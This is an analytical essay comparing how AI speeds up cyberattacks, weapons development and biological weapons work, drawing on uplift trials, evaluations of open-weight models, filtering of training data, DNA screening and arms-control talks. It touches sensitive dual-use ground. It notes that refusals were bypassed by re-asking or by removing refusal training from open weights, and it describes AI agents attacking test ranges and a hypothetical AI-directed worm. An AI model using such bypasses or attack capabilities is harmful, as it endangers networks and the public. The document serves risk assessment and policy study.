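As in an arms firm, AI speeds up only part of the work. With D days of work on a computer, P days of physical work and AI that makes the computer work s times faster, a project takes

T = D/s + P

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to three projects that would each take 100 days without AI. The splits between digital and physical work are illustrative, not measured.

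| Project | Digital days | Physical days | Total if digital work is 10 times faster | Total if digital work is instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 95 | 5 | 14.5 | 5 |
| New weapon | 50 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Biological project | 30 | 70 | 73 | 70 |

The same AI makes the cyberattack about seven times faster and the biological project 1.4 times faster. Later improvements widen the gap. If a better model does the digital work 100 times faster instead of 10, the cyberattack takes about 6 days instead of 14.5, while the biological project gets less than three days shorter.

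The middle row applies only to new weapons. A software update to existing weapons is much more like the cyberattack. When an enemy introduces a new decoy, developers can retrain the drones' recognition software and load the new version without building anything. They still need some test flights, because software that works on recorded footage may fail in fog. But an army with thousands of suitable drones could benefit from better AI within weeks.

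The weakest assumption in the model is that P stays the same. Much of the physical time in a laboratory is spent on failed attempts, and good advice could reduce their number. If the 70 physical days consist of seven ten-day attempts and AI cuts these to four, the project takes 43 days. This saves much more time than making all the computer work instant. If bad advice instead adds two attempts, the project takes 93 days, which removes most of the benefit.

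The model also assumes that the project eventually succeeds. An experienced team may care about finishing sooner, but a beginner may need AI's help to finish rather than give up.

### Cyberattack, weapons and biology side by side

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and experts dispute some of them, especially the one on hands-on skill in biology.

| | Cyberattack | Conventional weapons | Biology |
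|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Seconds to minutes | Seconds in simulation, days or weeks in real tests | Days to weeks |
| Hands-on skill | Very little | Some, for assembly and testing | Considerable, though less for simple tasks |
| Materials | A computer and a connection | Parts, explosives and a place to test | A laboratory and its supplies |
| Who can already do it | Many states, criminals and individuals | Nearly all states and many armed groups | Few |
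| Spread beyond the target | Sometimes | Rarely | Possible if a disease is contagious |
| Worst plausible harm | Billions of dollars, and deaths if essential services fail | Very large, but roughly in step with the number of weapons | Millions of deaths |
| Speed of defence | Hours to months | Weeks to months | Months to years |
| Incidents to learn from | Daily | Daily in wartime | Few attacks, many minor accidents |

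AI is especially useful where it can guess, test and guess again, so the speed of feedback matters. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave novices a harmless task that took about three days per attempt. At that rate, somebody who did nothing else could make 18 attempts in eight weeks. An AI agent testing guesses about a program, at ten seconds a test, gets 18 results in three minutes.

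Laboratory results are also harder to interpret than a crash report. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes unclear images and contradictory observations as routine. Even an agent that reads the results correctly may not know what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them for the next step. The best agents met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided, so an agent may have lost marks for a different but sensible choice. The best agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge they needed.

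Conventional weapons fall somewhere between cyberattacks and biological weapons in how quickly designers can test their work. A simulator can evaluate guidance software thousands of times in a few hours, but designers get only one result from each launch of a rocket motor.

Much of the skill needed in a laboratory is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Experts disagree about how much protection this offers. *Bio Plus X* (Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin, SIPRI, 2019) predicted that AI, robotics and 3D printing would make some steps towards a biological weapon easier, but judged that the expertise needed to use these technologies would still stop most people. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written by Jia, Bostock and Mak for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, warns against relying on inexperience as a safeguard, because the simplest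 forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

These views are easier to reconcile if the tasks differ in difficulty. Anthropic drew this kind of distinction in its *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September. It judged that its model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The card describes the model's cyber abilities as the strongest of any model Anthropic had released.

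Materials are a weaker barrier to biological weapons than to nuclear ones. Governments can try to track the small supply of material that will sustain a nuclear explosion. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that biology relies on equipment and supplies common in legitimate work. Some of these come from specialist suppliers, which makes it possible to screen DNA orders, whereas an attacker can write an exploit without ordering anything.

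AI's effect also depends on how many groups already have the ability to attack. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 groups could carry out a serious cyberattack and AI enabled another 100, the number of potential attackers would rise by 1 per cent. If only 20 groups could carry out a serious biological attack, another 100 would make the number six times as large. Helping a few novices matters far more in biology, where an international treaty bans the weapons and few groups have the expertise. AI can do more damage in cyberattack by helping the many existing attackers work faster.

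Malware and contagious diseases can multiply, whereas a gun harms only what it hits. If each case of a disease leads to two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round alone. This capacity to multiply is the main reason the worst plausible harm is so much greater in biology, where natural pandemics have killed millions of people.

Some classifications hide this difference. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares risks along seven dimensions, including whether the harm reaches people outside the activity that caused it. It puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks in one category and classes their harm as mostly limited to those directly involved. That may suit a small chemical attack, but it seems wrong for a disease that spreads between strangers.

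Defenders have the same mixture of digital and physical work as attackers. Fixing the PHP flaws took 71 days, but anyone with a server could then download the repair in minutes. Soldiers facing a new drone need nets, interceptors or different jammers, which factories have to make. The fastest vaccine programme so far, in 2020, took about 11 months, and health workers then had to vaccinate people one at a time. AI can speed up vaccine design, but it can do little to shorten the months of human trials. A slow attacker is therefore less reassuring in biology than in cyberspace, because the defence is slow as well.

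There are also few biological attacks to learn from. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes laboratory accidents as frequent and usually minor, and some forms of misuse as rarer but often more severe. People can learn about faulty procedures and equipment from accidents, but little about how many people want to cause an outbreak or what stops them.

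This makes a change in risk very hard to detect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future fivefold uplift in laboratory work with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. If that chance were 1 per cent a year, the chance of seeing no such outbreak in 20 years would be 82 per cent. If it doubled to 2 per cent a year, the chance of seeing none would still be 67 per cent, so 20 years without an outbreak would be weak evidence that the risk had not changed. By contrast, if successful cyberattacks doubled from 1,000 a year to 2,000, somebody counting them would probably notice within a month.

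### Biology on a screen

Early assessments of AI and biology relied heavily on expert judgement because there were so few attacks to study. Brockmann and colleagues interviewed officials and technical specialists, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023) also drew on many expert interviews. Researchers then tested AI models on written questions, with alarming results. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, a leading model of early 2025 beat 94 per cent of experts on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities.

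AI also helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had worked without it. But the models often did better alone than with a novice.

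AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar effect on planning. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan as a group that used only the internet. The success rate rises by less than the odds. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate with AI would have been 54 per cent, or 2.7 times as high.

On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with software, leading models did the work themselves, rather than helping a novice do it, and matched or exceeded human experts. AI can therefore carry out this kind of work itself in biology too, as long as the project stays on a computer.

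### Laboratory trials with novices

The largest public trial of whether this help carries over to the laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that stood in for more dangerous work. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

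The trial's main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group, which had no AI. Nine successes are too few to show that AI is useless in a laboratory. The trial's designers had expected 40.4 per cent of the AI group and 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

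Other results from the same trial look better for AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In one core task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it. A fivefold increase from those models is very unlikely, at least for beginners like these.

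Over the weeks, participants with access to AI grew less convinced that it was helping, while those without it increasingly believed that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense for manual work because video conveys movements better than text does.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND reanalysis of these results by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that much of the novices' trouble came before the hands-on laboratory work. In one task, participants first had to choose materials and a plan. The original records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly, and 12 of them succeeded. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt, so the success rate for people with a workable plan was 41 per cent, not 21 per cent.

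This matters for newer models because choosing a plan is digital work. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as ordering materials. If all of them had had a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who found a workable plan may have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 avoid several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

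Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried the three-day task, five with ChatGPT and five with only the internet. Three of the ChatGPT group finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the internet-only group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in ChatGPT's favour about one time in four.

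The paper gives totals of four successes with AI and three without after a second attempt, but it describes only one additional success in the internet group, which would bring that group's total to two. Staff also helped people who were stuck. Because of these problems, the pilot's success rates are less useful than its organisers' observations. For example, the model in an early version of the set-up kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

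AISI reports more positive results. Novices in its own studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Heavy use may be a result of success as well as a cause, since people who are making progress have more to ask about. Hong and colleagues checked for the same pattern in one of their tasks and found that heavier users did no better.

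*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from results like these that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That seems right for novices using the models of 2025. But neither laboratory trial tested trained biologists, who might gain more than novices because they can spot bad advice and already have the manual skills. Nor did the trials test whether AI helps people obtain equipment and materials, because the organisers supplied both.

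Newer evidence is arriving slowly. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices made plans with either the company's new model or an existing one, Kimi K3. Nobody carried out the plans, and the trial was too small to produce a statistically significant result. Reflection was still in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

### The same experiment with cyberattacks

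The best comparison from cybersecurity gave surprisingly similar results at first. AISI commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI and had all of them attempt three complete attack chains (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). AI had mostly insignificant effects on whether participants finished, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without it.

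On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for participants with technical skills. The novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started and perhaps kept them motivated. Hong and colleagues saw something similar in the laboratory. Participants with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but this rarely led to more people finishing.

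The two trials are not directly comparable. Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, while half of the AI users in the cyber trial had requests refused, which probably reduced the benefit they got from AI. The tasks and time limits also differed. Still, the trials give little reason to think that a chatbot from 2025 helped a novice hacker much more than a novice biologist.

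The two fields diverged once AI could carry out tasks itself instead of only assisting people. In a follow-up to its trial, RAND compared AI agents with the human participants and found that the agents available in April 2026 made offensive cyber abilities available to far more people than the 2025 chatbots had, including people with no special expertise. A novice no longer needs to be able to follow instructions for an attack, because an agent can type the commands itself. The Astra models succeeded against Zero Energy a few months later.

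AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* shows another advantage of entirely digital work. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used in an attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker who is stuck can therefore try paying for more computing. A biologist can also buy more advice this way, but more computing doesn't make cells grow faster.

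For the same reason, trials of people with chatbots go out of date faster in cybersecurity. Within days of getting access to a new agent, testers can run it on an old cyber range. Repeating the main laboratory trial would require a new group of novices and another eight weeks, by which time developers might have released a better model.

### Computer worms also spread out of control

Cyberweapons can also spread out of control, as NotPetya did in 2017. In June of that year, attackers hid the program in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used. It then spread between Windows computers on its own, using stolen passwords and a flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier, and scrambled their data. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk, which was not an obvious target, expected to lose up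 to $300 million.

A cyberattack can therefore realistically cause $10 billion in harm. But unlike deaths in a pandemic, much of the damage from NotPetya could be reversed. A worm can infect only computers that have a suitable weakness and a connection to an infected machine, and their owners can disconnect them, erase them and start again. Maersk's chairman said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, though some data and money were lost permanently.

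The difference would shrink if a worm disrupted hospitals or power grids for long enough to kill many people. AI could also remove one of the limits on worms. NotPetya had a fixed set of methods, so a computer without the right weakness was safe unless the worm had a working password for it. A worm directed by an AI agent might look for a different way into each network. It would need access to a capable model, either over a connection that defenders could cut or on computers powerful enough to run one, so it may be hard to build. Open-weight models that run on ordinary machines would make it more practical.

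### Laboratories that AI can run

The physical barrier in biology is partly the need for a person to do the laboratory work, which robots could take over. Brockmann and colleagues wrote in 2019 that new technologies could automate steps that used to need manual work. In *ABC-Bench*, a model wrote a procedure and ran it successfully on a laboratory robot.

Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a more ambitious system called AutoDNA, which scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature*. A user asks for an experiment in ordinary language, and AI agents plan it and operate the instruments. Turner notes that the user may no longer need practical expertise, but the system still needs people who have it. People built the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, repaired some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations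 did not involve living cells or animals, and the scientists did not test how much the system would help a novice.

Robots change who can do the biological project more than they change how long it takes. Its 70 physical days might consist of 40 days of handling and 30 days of waiting for something to grow or react. If robots halve the handling time, the project takes 53 days instead of 73. If they make the handling instant, it still takes 33 days because the waiting remains. But with robots, a user who could never have learned the handling might get a result.

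So this objection is a strong one against any argument that relies on novices being clumsy. For now, the barrier is shifting from skill towards access. A person without laboratory training would have to own an automated laboratory, which is expensive and takes experts to set up, or persuade the owner of one to run the experiment. A government with its own laboratory avoids both problems, but it can also hire biologists, so automation adds less to what it could already do.

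### Cheap drones and the price of a weapon

A similar objection applies to conventional weapons. In the model, a new weapon takes 50 days of physical work, and the table lists parts and explosives as a barrier, yet an attack drone can cost a few hundred dollars. For somebody modifying hobby drones, the digital share of the work may be closer to a cyberattack's than to a missile programme's.

This is a good reason not to treat all weapons alike, but even with cheap parts, every additional drone needs its own airframe, battery and explosive, and somebody to launch it. At the illustrative cost of $1,080 per hit for a drone with good navigation and steering, 1,000 hits would cost about $1.1 million and use more than 1,500 drones. An army can easily afford that. A small group might find the money, but would struggle to obtain that much explosive and launch that many drones unnoticed.

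An attacker has to double the number of drones to double the number of hits. A single drone can do disproportionate damage if it hits something like a fuel depot, but it can't copy itself. Malware can copy itself at almost no cost, and a contagious disease spreads without any further work by the person who released it.

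## Where AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons can be controlled

Governments and AI developers can limit who uses a capable model, keep dangerous knowledge out of its training, control the materials an attacker needs, restrict what people may do with a weapon, or improve defences. The table shows roughly how much each measure can help in the three fields.

| | Cyberattack | Conventional weapons | Biology |
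|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | A delay of some months | Little, since drones run small models of their own | A delay, which protects more because few groups have the skill |
| Knowledge in the model | Some, but skill at coding carries over | Little | More, because the knowledge is specialised |
| Materials | Hardly any to control | Explosives and whole weapons more than drone parts | DNA orders and some equipment |
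| Rules on use | Lawful within limits | Lawful within limits | A ban on the whole class |
| Defence | Fast where somebody maintains the software | Weeks to months | Slow |

### Limits on who can use a model

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can check customers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can also give defenders a head start through an arrangement called trusted access, as Anthropic did by releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. The main difficulty with trusted access is that a defender and an attacker may send the same request, since both want to find a flaw and prove that it can be exploited. The developer therefore has to judge the customer, perhaps by checking who employs them or who owns the software. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source library may fail checks that a bank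 would pass easily.

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice.

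*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Such an order could lead a company to withdraw its model, because an online service usually has no record of its customers' nationality, only their email addresses and payment cards, and an American company may well have foreign engineers.

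The withdrawal lasted 19 days. Open-weight models limit what any such measure can achieve, because they reach the same abilities some months later and nobody can withdraw them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matched each leading open model to an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the longer Last Ones range, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

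Other estimates of the lag are similar for hacking and shorter for general capability. Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a different index and a newer model, GLM-5.3. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) put the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on general capability at the start of December.

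AISI then compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's restricted models from June, on new ranges with stronger security than its earlier ones (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). On a small corporate network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These samples are too small to show which model is better, but they make a large gap unlikely. Neither model completed Zero Energy, so the Astra models are still well ahead of any model people can download.

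Restricting Mythos 5 therefore gave defenders about five months, from June until Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November. The benefit depends on how defenders use the time. Suppose a defender's model finds a serious flaw on the first day, the repair takes 71 days, as it did for PHP, and owners then install it at the pace Verizon measured, with half of the remaining systems patched every 55 days. About half of the systems would still be unpatched after four months, and about 17 per cent after seven. The three extra months would protect about a third of all systems in this example, so even a temporary restriction can be worthwhile, although it doesn't help with flaws that only the next model will find.

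Once an open model is released, attackers can use it without most of the protections. The developer can't monitor or ban users, and anyone with the weights can often train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Attackers may not need to do even that. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again, and K3.1 Pro refused nothing. Open models are also cheap. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro also got less far. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

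Access limits matter much less for weapons already in the field. A drone's image recogniser is a small program that an arms maker can train on its own footage, so a developer's rules about what a chatbot may help with don't affect it. In biology, restrictions on general-purpose models give defenders the same few months as in cyber. That delay may protect more people than it does in cyber, since fewer groups could do the work without help, but defenders need more time to prepare.

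### Removing knowledge from the training data

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro. It removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general coding, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it did not want its open release to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

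Moonshot also trained a similar version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts to its hacking skills, which makes this case unusually informative. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
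| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing material about hacking doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released version was still 47.7 percentage points better at hacking than K3, about five-sixths of the unfiltered version's 57.2-point improvement.

Most of hacking is ordinary programming. A programmer fixing a program that trusts a false file size has to work out what happens when the size is wrong, and so does an attacker exploiting it. A model that learns to debug code, read error reports, write scripts and manage servers has learned most steps of an attack without seeing one described. It can also test its attempts and learn from the results, so it can rediscover much of what the developer left out of its training. A developer could remove that ability only by removing the coding skill that customers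 pay for.

A small cut in a model's success rate on each task can still matter over a long attack. If an attack needed five tasks like those in Moonshot's test, with one try at each, the unfiltered model would finish 61 per cent of the time and the released one 35 per cent. With two independent tries at each task, the figures would be 96 and 83 per cent. Filtering therefore helps most when an attacker can't retry, for example because defenders are watching. The AISI ranges had no active defenders, which may be one reason K3.1 Pro did so well on them.

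The predecessor, Kimi K3, also shows how quickly a reassuring test result can become outdated. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a benchmark in which a model is given a vulnerability and must build a complete exploit. K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Three months later, Moonshot had a model that was far better at such work, even after the cuts.

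In biology, filtering seems to work better. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the training text, then trained language models from scratch. The models performed much worse on that subject and about as well on others. Their performance on it stayed low even when the researchers trained them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Filtering therefore suits open-weight models, whose users can undo refusal training far more easily than filtering.

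Much of biology consists of facts learned from experiments. A model can't deduce these facts from general skill, as it can deduce what a line of code does, and it can't run a quick test to find them. A developer can also leave out a narrow area of biology without making the model useless to most customers.

The comparison with Moonshot's result is loose, though. The filtered biology models had 6.9 billion parameters, while K3 has nearly 3 trillion, and larger models may infer more of the missing information from the remaining training data. O'Brien and colleagues mostly tested knowledge, whereas Moonshot tested whether the model could carry out the task. The filtered models could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt, so access to a search engine would make up for a good deal of what filtering removed.

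### DNA, drone parts and code

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon may need to order DNA, which gives the supplier a chance to refuse. Suppliers can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. An international consortium of suppliers has done this voluntarily since 2009. Screening doesn't depend on whether the buyer used AI, or on which model, so it still works when an open-weight model becomes as capable as the leading closed ones.

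AI can weaken the screening itself. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI design tools to alter proteins of concern on a computer, and found that screening software missed many of the altered versions. The software's makers then updated it, and on average it caught about 97 per cent of the versions judged most likely to work. This is like patching a program, except that a few suppliers can install the update for everybody. Incomplete coverage is the more lasting weakness. If suppliers with 80 per cent of the market screen their orders, they may stop far fewer than 80 per cent of malicious buyers, since a buyer can look for one that doesn't screen.

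Conventional weapons also need materials, and governments have controlled exports of guns, missiles and explosives for decades. Drones are harder to control because their motors, cameras and small computers have so many civilian uses. The Nvidia computers in Russian drones show that restricted parts can reach a sanctioned country. Controls can still make the parts more expensive. In the earlier example of a $500 drone with $200 of guidance electronics, tripling the price of the electronics would raise the cost of each hit from $1,080 to about $1,700. That is less than the $2,500 per hit for an unguided drone, so the army would keep buying the electronics.

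Writing an exploit doesn't require ordering any materials, but governments have still tried to control hacking tools as exports. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added equipment and software for running "intrusion software" to their control lists. Security researchers objected that the rules might stop them from sending proof of a flaw to a colleague abroad, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The PHP repair depended on this kind of exchange between researchers and maintainers.

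In October 2026, China proposed its own controls, which would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware and restrict AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. It isn't clear how the rules would treat general-purpose models. About three weeks later, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone in the world can download and that can do much of what the restricted tools do.

The chips used to train models are the closest thing AI has to a material that can be controlled. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin. If chip controls work, they keep Chinese open models further behind, which would make limits on access more useful. They can't do much about a model that is already public, because an attack that costs $42 in computing doesn't need a data centre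 full of restricted chips.

### A banned class of weapon and two lawful ones

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The ban depends on purpose, so a state may keep a dangerous microbe to make a vaccine but not a weapon. The treaty needs no special clause about AI, because it bans biological weapons whether or not their makers used AI.

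No such ban covers cyber operations or most conventional arms. The laws of war allow an army to attack military targets if it distinguishes them from civilians and does not expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. These laws apply to drones that pick their own targets just as they apply to rifles. A cyberattack on an enemy's communications can also be lawful, and states spy on one another's computers, which no general treaty prohibits. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but that norm isn't binding.

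Developers and governments can reasonably forbid AI models from helping anyone make biological weapons, because no government may lawfully make them. But forbidding all help with guidance software or exploits would also deny help to soldiers defending their country and companies testing their own networks.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 its 128 members agreed in Geneva to draw up an international instrument on these weapons, but did not decide whether it will be binding. A group of government experts will write the text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend what form it should take.

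Most states wanted more from the conference. Løvold describes the proposals made beforehand in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Seven countries from several regions asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, the incoming committee chair, then suggested 15 days in each of the two years and a draft by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

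JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the seven as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They and many others argue that states did not write the existing laws of war with automated targeting in mind. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, so its count includes states that may not be ready to sign.

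The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The convention decides by consensus, so their opposition prevented a mandate for treaty negotiations. Some countries objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "elaborate", as its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

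Thöni called the result a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them. The new mandate commits states to producing a text, not just holding more discussions. But they will decide what to do with that text under the same consensus rule, so Russia or the United States can block a binding version then too.

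The Russian argument is somewhat persuasive in a case like the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because an attack on civilians is illegal whether a person or a program aims the drone. But it is hard to decide who is responsible if the operator selected only an area and the software selected the propane tank. A new rule could settle that in advance, for example by requiring a person to approve each target or by limiting where and for how long a weapon may search. Thöni expects the talks to separate weapons that the laws of war forbid from those that states may use under regulation.

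### Why AI in a weapon is hard to verify

Inspectors can't count autonomous weapons as easily as missiles, because the same drone, with the same camera and computer, may wait for an operator's approval or attack on its own depending on a setting. An army could show inspectors a drone that requires approval and change the setting an hour later. It would also be reluctant to let anyone read the code, since a rival could learn from it how the software recognises tanks and use that to hide its own.

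A drone's hardware gives some evidence of whether an operator approved its attack. A drone with no radio or cable can't receive approval in flight, but it may just be flying to fixed coordinates, as with the V2U. Finding a radio proves even less, because the operator may never have used it. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned a great deal from the drone's computer only because nobody had encrypted it, and Russia can easily correct that mistake.

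States could require weapons to record who approved each attack. After an incident such as the Minab school strike, these records might help a government establish what its own forces did. They are much less useful for checking an enemy's conduct, because the enemy holds the records and may alter them or refuse to hand them over.

Cyberweapons are probably even harder to control through inspections. A government that showed inspectors its exploits would risk making them useless, because the inspectors could tell the software's makers, who could then fix the flaws. There is also no agreed way for a government to prove that it has no exploits left.

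Verification is a serious problem in biology too, where the same equipment can be used in a vaccine factory or a weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it, and negotiations on a verification system collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The ban still makes evidence easier to interpret, because a single filled biological bomb proves a violation even if nobody ever drops it. Finding a warehouse full of drones does not show how an army will use them.

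### Why defence has more of the work to do

In the earlier hypothetical example, 10,000 groups could already carry out a serious cyberattack and 20 a serious biological one, and AI would enable 100 more in each field. Perfect limits on access to AI would keep out these newcomers, removing 83 per cent of the potential attackers in biology (100 of 120) but only about 1 per cent in cyber (100 of 10,100). The cyber figure understates the value of the limits, because they would also stop existing hackers from using AI to work faster. Even so, most of the danger in cyber comes from people who can already attack, and better defence works against all of them.

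Partial success also helps more when harm doesn't spread by itself. If interceptors and jammers stop 90 per cent of drones, they prevent roughly 90 per cent of the damage. But if ten people each try to start an epidemic and the authorities have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10), and one may be enough for a disaster. Computer worms fall between these cases because they spread by themselves but owners can disconnect infected machines.

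Defenders of networks and cities can also improve during attacks, because they soon learn whether a patch or a new interceptor works. Health authorities can rarely do this, so they have much more reason to rely on preventing attacks.

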